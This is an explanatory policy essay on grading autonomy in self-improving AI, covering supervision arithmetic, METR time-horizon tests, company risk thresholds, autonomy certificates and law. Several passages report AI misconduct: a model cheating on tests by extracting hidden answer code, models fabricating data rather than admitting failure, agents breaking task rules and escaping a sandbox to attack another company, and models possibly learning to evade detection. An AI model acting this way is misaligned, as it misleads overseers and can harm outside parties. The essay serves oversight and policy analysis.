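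Even a capability score depends on the scaffold, the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the neutral scaffold of ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments. It scored 99.9% with a specialised scaffold that rival developers could not use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

A defender of grading systems by autonomy could reply that J3016 grades a feature by the roles its maker designed, whatever the user does. Feng and colleagues likewise treat autonomy as the developer's design decision. But Anthropic lets users of Claude Code choose between roles, whereas a carmaker fixes a feature's roles before selling it. By default the user approves each action, but she can switch that off. If she set the agent to improve its own scaffold, changing this setting would change its work from assisted to bounded, even though the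 model and code stayed the same.

An autonomy grade therefore can't belong to a system alone, but it can belong to a configuration, meaning a specific model in a specific scaffold, with specific permissions, on a specific date. The drawback is that a company's product has as many grades as it has settings, and an outsider has to find out which settings people use.

### Stating the domain in advance

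The maker of a motorway driving feature can list the roads, speeds and weather it should handle, but there is no such list for a general-purpose model with tools. Its developer could list the tools instead, such as a browser, an email account and a program that runs code. However, running code lets the model do anything software can do.

Unlike carmakers, AI developers learn what their products are for partly by watching how people use them. About half of the nearly one million tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents were for software engineering. Others involved trading cryptocurrency, retrieving patients' medical records, and moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory. Anthropic could not always tell whether these actions were real or simulated, and it could not reliably link separate calls that belonged to the same task.

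One official definition even makes a fixed domain incompatible with autonomy. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, defines an autonomous system as one able to modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, as Gipiškis and colleagues quote it. A robotaxi that can't decide to leave its city would not be autonomous in this sense, even at Level 4. The same standard has a six-step scale of automation much like J3016's, which makes sense only if readers distinguish automation from autonomy. The definition is too narrow for everyday use, but it matters for self-improvement because a system that can change its own goal or domain is close to the general level, and no one can say beforehand where it will stop.

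For anything short of that, developers can describe the domain by what an agent can access instead of by its tasks. They can list the files it may change, the networks it may reach and the money it may spend without predicting what it will do with them. This suits self-improvement well because engineers can let an agent edit a spam filter's detection code, but not its test messages, without foreseeing its edits. Goujon's policies for company software work similarly.

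The reply is convincing where something outside the agent enforces the limits, but instructions alone are weak. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis uses to test agents on long tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. In the benchmark's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report. The count includes any breach, however minor, so it doesn't show how far the models strayed. Still, a company that stated its agent's domain only in a prompt would be relying on a method that failed in 98% of those attempts.

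Enforced limits can also be incomplete. Developers often run agents in a container, a closed-off part of a computer from which the agent can't directly alter the machine. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent in a container can still reach the internet by default and may gain wider access by calling other systems.

A driving feature must also detect when it is about to leave its domain. Claude Code shows some sign of a similar ability, since it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But it mostly stops to ask what the user wants or to get missing information. In 35% of cases it offers a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needs a password or other access. None of the five most common reasons is that the task is beyond what it can do reliably.

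Developers can state limits on a system's access in advance, but they usually can't state the range of tasks it will perform. Anyone assigning a grade that depends on a domain should specify whether the domain limits access or tasks, and what enforces that limit.

### What a supervisor's approval is worth

The user of a Level 3 car may have only seconds to take over. Someone who reviews an AI system's changes can usually take longer over each one, but may face hundreds of them. Suppose agents produce *n* changes a day, a reviewer reads *k* of them carefully, and she catches a fraction *d* of the faults in what she reads. If she picks at random and approves the rest unread, she catches a share of all faults equal to

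*dk*/*n*.

To use invented figures, if she reads 50 of 500 changes and *d* = 0.9, she catches 9% of the faults. If 10 of the 500 changes are faulty, about nine get through, all with her approval. Now suppose an automatic monitor chooses the 50 and includes 8 of the 10 faulty changes. She then catches about seven, eight times as many for the same amount of reading, but the monitor is doing much of the supervising, and she will never read the faults it misses. Anthropic already works this way internally, using automatic systems to select the few transcripts that a person reads.

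Programmers who use Claude Code rely less on step-by-step approval as they gain experience. They let it act without approval about 20% of the time in their first 50 sessions and over 40% of the time by 750 sessions. Anthropic found that, among its customers' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. The 87% and 67% are upper bounds because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

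Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This suggests to Anthropic that they have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, rather than neglecting oversight. The company therefore advises governments not to require approval of every action, since this would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its argument is sound within limits, because approving a change without reading it adds little besides delay.

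However, the interruptions are only modest evidence of good supervision. In 32% of those that Anthropic sampled, users supplied corrections or missing technical context. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% users either had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct Claude in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many mistakes they let pass.

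Software is also unusually easy to check, because a reviewer can run it. Research is harder to check, and two benchmarks in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* show why. ResearchArena had coding agents carry out whole research projects. Automated reviewers who saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers about as highly as the average human submission to a leading machine-learning conference. Reviews that also covered the code and data showed that those ratings were too high. SciIntegrity-Bench gave seven models tasks for which the necessary data were missing. All seven made up synthetic data instead of reporting that they couldn't do the task, differing only in whether they disclosed it. A supervisor who read only the final report would have approved some of that work. Checking the evidence behind each change takes longer than reading the change, so *k* is smaller for research than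 for code.

Supervisors can improve their odds by choosing what to read. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, or 4 in every 500, which one person could examine with care. Selective reading helps less with self-improvement, because an agent may build many later changes on a reversible mistake before anyone finds it. The survey also cites an economics study in which reliability depended less on the model's capability than on how people organised the work, including committing to a plan beforehand and deciding who was accountable.

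On this evidence, a person can supervise a few changes, or many that are easy to test, but can't meaningfully approve everything that a large group of research agents produces. The assisted level on the five-level scale depends on that approval, which is another reason to doubt that programmatic improvement belongs above it. A company that calls its work assisted should at least report how many changes each reviewer approves and how long she spends on them.

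### Reading the code

An outsider who wants to check a grade can inspect the software or test it. Cihon and colleagues tried inspection in February 2025, partly because it is cheap and avoids the risk of running the agent. They chose ten applications based on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers read each application's code and scored five attributes as showing lower, middle or higher autonomy. Many of the clues are single settings, such as the one that determines whether an agent consults its user after every step, only about when to stop, or never.

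The table shows how many applications received each score after the raters reached a consensus. Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the agent can take | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment it can reach | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| How freely its parts interact | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
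| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| How well people can observe it | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which counts as substantial. The 0.30 for actions looks bad for the method, since a list of permitted actions should be among the easiest things to read from code. Part of the reason is that developers can add their own tools outside the framework. But kappa also punishes lopsided scores. It equals

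(*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *P* is the share of rater pairs that agree and *E* is the share expected by chance. If the individual ratings were spread like the consensus, *E* for actions is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.30 means that the raters agreed about 78% of the time. The same sum for the human in the loop gives 84%. The two attributes are closer in reliability than their kappas suggest.

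A bigger difficulty is interpreting the scores. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. Both arrangements are visible in the code, but the code doesn't show which is more autonomous. In one application, called Dream Team, one sub-agent consults a person while the sub-agents that do the work don't. Platforms such as AutoGen Studio let users build agents with several degrees of autonomy, so even a perfect reading of the code would not produce one grade.

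The method also left out the agent's goals and what happens when it fails, because these depend on the model and on how people deploy it. Leaving out failures is a serious gap because J3016's levels depend partly on what happens when a system fails. If the company shares its code, inspection can therefore confirm only part of a grade, mainly the agent's permissions and approval steps.

### Running the tests

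The best-known outside measurement of AI agents is METR's 50% time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the experts' time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty and doesn't show how long an agent can act alone.

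In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts.

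| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

One set of runs can support such different results because the success rate depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator drops those runs. So its horizon might be below, above or exactly 16 hours. Sol's ranking changes too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure for Sol's horizon puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos,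 while the highest is many times the lowest.

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement, and it considers its tasks unreliable for horizons above 16 hours. The usual rule is arguably right, because a customer doesn't get what she asked for when the model cheats. But for grading autonomy, the cheating may be more informative than the horizon, because a model that works out how to reach a hidden answer has gone outside the limits people set, and a bounded system is supposed to stay inside them. The cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model either, since METR thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect it.

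METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also puts the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The two assessments agree, but METR's relied partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied.

The terms of access also limit such checks. METR worked on Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR wasn't trying to verify whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

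Better tests are coming, though they may be harder to score. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's results on an updated set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer and more open-ended work. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. That result is informative about systems that might one day run AI research, but it depends on people's opinions, so evaluators will again have to show that different judges agree.

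Outsiders can therefore check who approves what, if they can see the code and the settings in use. They can't yet measure the most capable models reliably, and a model's good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence. METR was somewhat reassured because Sol's misconduct was easy to see. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection, and ruling this out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

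## What rules can rest on a level

A rule that depends on a level imposes a duty, such as getting a permit or stopping work, when a system reaches that level. The company therefore has to be able to tell which level its system is at before harm occurs, and someone who gains nothing from a low rating has to be able to check it. It should also be hard to lower the rating without lowering the risk, because otherwise a company can avoid the duty by relabeling its product. SAE International did not write J3016 as law, and regulators who used it as law have had trouble with this last condition.

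### Declaring a lower level

California's rules for testing automated cars on public roads use J3016 to define an autonomous test vehicle as one whose technology can operate at Level 3, 4 or 5. A company that tests one needs a permit, trained test drivers and $5 million of insurance or its equivalent. For years it also had to file an annual report on how often its drivers took over. These duties did not apply to companies testing Level 2 features.

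In late 2020 Tesla began giving customers an unfinished feature that steered through city streets, turned at junctions and stopped at traffic lights. Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the feature was at Level 2, because the driver had to watch the road constantly. J3016 partly supports that classification, since a level depends on the role the maker assigns to the driver. But J3016 also classifies a prototype by the level its maker is designing for, and Tesla was selling the feature under the name "Full Self-Driving". Customers kept testing it without the reports that Waymo had to file for cars with paid test drivers. The department accepted Tesla's classification at first, but said in January 2022 that it was reconsidering. That July it accused Tesla of misleading advertising, a charge that doesn't depend on the feature's level.

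UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, relies less on the manufacturer's own claims. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 features under J3016, and sets requirements they must meet before an authority approves them. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the system must start a risk-minimising manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the request. J3016 makes that manoeuvre optional at Level 3. The system must also check that the driver is available and record when it asks them to take over.

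A carmaker could still avoid Regulation 157 by designing its feature for Level 2. But since 2024 the UN has had a separate regulation for such driver-assistance systems, so the carmaker would still have duties, though different ones. Regulating both levels is probably the best protection against relabelling. For self-improving AI, this would mean attaching duties to assisted improvement too, so that a company would gain less by keeping a nominal approver.

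### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written policies that tie precautions to the extent to which AI can do or speed up AI research, but none of these policies uses the five levels.

| Company and threshold | Trigger | Mainly measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Usefulness | Stronger security |
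| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Capability or speed-up | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated research | AI that fully automates research or dramatically speeds it up | Autonomy or speed-up | A published case that the risk is acceptable |
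| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Speed-up | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Autonomy | Stronger security still, and the same review |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model has crossed a threshold, but a score alone does not settle the question. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which weighs them with all the other evidence and can ask for deeper study, including by outside experts. The group then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

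Anthropic also decides for itself, and publishes its reasoning in risk reports and in the system cards that accompany new models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February 2026 risk report relied heavily on evidence outsiders couldn't see: internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. When Anthropic rewrote its policy that month, it also removed its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, so crossing a threshold now mainly obliges the company to explain itself. Under the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, the company uses early-warning tests, and its own governance bodies decide how to respond.

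Autonomy has a smaller place in OpenAI's framework than it once had. The April 2025 version split an older category, "Model Autonomy", into three. Self-improvement became one of the capabilities OpenAI tracks most closely, while the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without direction and the ability to survive and replicate became subjects for further research. OpenAI separated self-improvement because its particular danger is a rapid acceleration that is hard to follow, and because it needs different tests. Those reasons are sensible, but as a result, a model at High for self-improvement needs stronger security against theft, while the table of safeguards for that threshold adds nothing about how staff supervise the model's work.

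### Fast with people, slow without them

OpenAI equates its Critical threshold with "fully automated AI R&D", but one of the two ways to reach it doesn't require automation. The framework's example is a generation of progress that takes 4 weeks, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. If a laboratory reached that pace with AI assistants while its researchers chose every project and approved every change, it would meet the test for Critical, even though all its work would count as assisted on the five-level scale.

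Suppose a second laboratory's agents pick the projects, run them and install the results without people, but are no better than average researchers, and a new generation still takes 20 weeks. This laboratory is fully automated in the ordinary sense but meets neither of OpenAI's tests. It might well cross Google DeepMind's automation threshold, which is about doing a team's work at a similar cost, without crossing its acceleration threshold.

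The fast laboratory may produce new capabilities before anyone has built safeguards against them, so a speed trigger suits rules about pace, such as a delay before the next training run. In the slow laboratory, a bad change can pass from one generation to the next without anyone looking at it, which is why an autonomy trigger suits rules about supervision, such as who must approve a change to the tests.

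In October 2026, Anthropic resembled the fast laboratory but was much slower. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as quickly as before, but The Indian Express reports that human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant. Anthropic's own automation index showed no work at its top level.

The speed test in OpenAI's framework also comes late, because it requires the faster pace to last several months. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce about 15 months' worth of progress at that earlier pace, so a company that relied on this indicator would learn that it had reached the threshold three model generations after the speed-up began. OpenAI calls the test a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman agent, but it doesn't define "superhuman" for a research scientist.

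### Had Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's threshold has had the most public testing. METR reviewed the February risk report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion on automated research. One reason was the staff survey, since earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rated the risk from automated research as low. Anthropic judged the model well below its human researchers and engineers, and found that the model sped up research in line with existing trends. METR's outside tests were consistent with this. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. thezvi notes that the same card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

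Six weeks later, there was more reason for concern. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not write the assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, concluded from it that the company had passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

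The numbers show why informed people can disagree. The Indian Express gives METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Applying METR's 80% share for AI to the part of the pace above 1 gives a speed-up due to AI alone of

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

| Growth rate compared with before | Speed-up due to AI, at 80% | Twofold? |
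|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (low end) | 1.40 | No |
| 1.9 (estimate) | 1.72 | No |
| 2.8 (high end) | 2.44 | Yes |

Total growth would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI's contribution came to a factor of two. METR's best estimate is below 2.25, but its interval includes both 1.40 and 2.44, so Anthropic couldn't prove that it was under the threshold, nor could a regulator prove that it was over. Any law that used such a threshold would need to settle who bears the burden of proof, and that choice could matter more than whether the threshold is 2 or 2.5.

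The choice of what to grade also matters. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it again did not treat the threshold as triggered. The blogger thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody could be confident of that judgment after METR's report. He also pointed out that METR's estimate refers to a stronger model that Anthropic was using internally. Anthropic might therefore be right about the model it released, even if its research as a whole had passed the threshold. The company seems a better unit to grade than the model when the risk arises inside the company. METR (2025) had already planned to assess each developer as a whole rather than one model at a time.

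Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report and agreed with many of its conclusions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where the company stands against its scaling policy. Until that report appears, the public can't tell whether the threshold has been crossed and can see no consequence either way.

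### When a company does declare a crossing

In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, though for cybersecurity, not self-improvement. The episode suggests how a self-improvement trigger might work in practice.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Critics asked whether this already met the Critical threshold for cyber capability. A model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Fortune (2026) reported a view that the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw than the agents had used, such as one giving deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied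 that if such an attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. He was right that the public couldn't tell how it worked. The phrase "superhuman research-scientist agent" would leave at least as much room for argument.

OpenAI determined on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might be at Critical, and confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that it was. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only some of the work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, a hold on the largest planned run, and many Astra workloads that stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. Other Astra work continued because it already met the new requirements. OpenAI set those requirements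 itself, so it also controlled how long the halt lasted.

Some of the most useful precautions didn't depend on the declaration. OpenAI now monitors all tool-using training and evaluation of its stronger models. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These duties depend on what people are about to do with a model, which is much easier to observe than whether the model is superhuman.

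Still, the threshold probably helped. OpenAI had promised in advance to take a Critical model seriously, and it slowed down to its own disadvantage. A company with no written threshold would have more easily found reasons to continue.

### Certificates of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit such as METR or a company, issue autonomy certificates. An autonomy certificate is a digital document that gives the highest level at which an agent may operate. It covers one set of technical specifications (the model, its instructions and its tools) in one environment. Because the certificate applies to a specific configuration, it partly solves the problem that the same system can have several levels.

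To get a certificate, the developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer then runs its own private tests. If the results agree with the case, it grants the certificate. Otherwise, it asks for a changed agent or a better case. Other developers and agents can read the certificate before they work with the agent.

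Feng and colleagues recognise that a level can be a poor guide to risk. They imagine an L5 agent that earns money by itself and an L4 agent that can do so only after its user clicks to approve. A company's safety rules might treat only the L5 agent as dangerous because only it passes the test alone, yet the L4 agent is almost as risky, since it needs just one click. They use the example to argue for examining degrees of autonomy more closely. The example also counts against any rule that is less strict with an agent because its certificate is for L4.

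Self-improvement creates a bigger difficulty, because a certificate lapses when the agent's specifications change. The developer then has to renew it, though a minor update might get a faster review. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code over 80 rounds in about two weeks. Under a strict reading of this rule, each new version would need a new certificate, so the issuer would have to review more than five a day. A loose reading would let the agent drift far from the version the issuer tested.

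It would be more practical to certify the limits around a self-improving agent than the agent itself. An issuer could verify that the agent can't edit its tests, reach the internet or install a change without a named person's approval. The certificate would stay valid however many times the agent changed within those limits, and would lapse if anyone changed the limits themselves. The five roles describe only how the agent deals with its user, so the scheme would also need to cover who controls the agent's software.

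### Waiting periods and ceilings

At the end of November 2026 two companies proposed rules for the whole industry that don't depend on autonomy levels. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a link between the pace of development and progress in safety. InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, and that the rules would cover internal training and use.

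The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model may help improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version. An advantage of a fixed wait is that it slows fast developers most. If a generation takes 20 weeks to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle from 140 days to 230, and the laboratory produces 39% fewer generations a year. If AI has cut the building time to 4 weeks, the same wait lengthens the cycle from 28 days to 118, and the laboratory produces 76% fewer. With a 14-day wait, this faster laboratory would produce only a third fewer.

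These figures overstate the effect, because the previous model can keep doing research during the wait. A company might also release improvements in steps too small to count as a new model. But the end of training and a model's first use in research both leave records, so an inspector could enforce a wait without deciding how autonomous the model was. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports a much stricter proposal, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

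OpenAI proposed limits on capability instead. Under the plan, as described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed limit, and the industry could raise the limits as confidence in those safeguards grew. OpenAI wants to base the limits mainly on perplexity, its measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures.

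A ceiling based on perplexity alone would also miss any improvement made outside the language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved without any change to its language model, so the model's perplexity stayed the same.

### What the law required in December 2026

No law or standard in force in December 2026 appears to adopt levels of AI self-improvement. The international standard for AI terminology has a scale of automation, but it doesn't grade how far a system improves itself. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Newsweek's Stanton (2026) reported that federal legislation in the United States had largely stalled, but expected that to change when Democrats took over Congress in January.

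Some laws do require companies to set their own thresholds. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the California act, the largest developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of such risks from internal use of their models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. Companies can sign the EU code as a way of complying with the AI Act. Under the code, they define their own measurable tiers of risk, and the capabilities to consider include the ability to automate AI research.

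When legislators have set a threshold themselves, they have based it on the amount of computing used to train a model. California's act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Developers know roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts, and they can't declare a lower figure without falsifying records. Legislators accepted this measure because they could enforce it, though it is a crude measure of risk, since a better training method can produce a more capable model with less computing. A self-improvement level might track risk better, but it would be much harder to prove.

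### Thresholds or regular reports?

The argument for thresholds is that they commit people in advance. People who agree on a threshold early don't yet know who will be ahead when someone reaches it, and they have time to prepare safeguards. OpenAI says its High threshold for self-improvement is meant to ensure that investment in safety is well advanced before a model reaches Critical. Reporting alone doesn't oblige a company to act, even if it reports faster progress every quarter.

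The case for regular reporting is that acceleration may have no natural threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute equates recursive self-improvement with the full automation of AI research. A rule that applied only from that point would have required nothing of Anthropic while its pace of improvement roughly doubled. Thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just below them, as a carmaker does by declaring a system Level 2, whereas monthly figures show how close a company is to a threshold as well as when it crosses.

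Reports can be out of date by the time they appear. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and if a new generation of models took 4 weeks, such a report would describe models nearly three generations old. Companies also need to report the same things in the same way, and at present they don't.

The stronger arrangement would use both, with a different trigger for each duty. Reporting should start early and depend on something hard to dispute, such as computing power, so that no company can postpone it by contesting its level. Reports should cover the measured pace of progress and the share of changes that people approve. The more demanding duties could then apply when a company lets a new model work on its successor, removes human approval from a class of changes, or gives a system the power to alter its own tests. These acts correspond closely to the boundaries between assisted,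 bounded and general self-improvement, but an inspector can check a company's records for them without first agreeing on a level.

A halt is harder to tie to a single act, because the reason for it may be speed alone. Legislators would probably need a numerical threshold like Anthropic's, and the rule would have to specify the baseline, the method and the burden of proof. METR's interval from 1.5 to 2.8 suggests that such a rule would sometimes stop a company that was below the threshold or fail to stop one that was above it.
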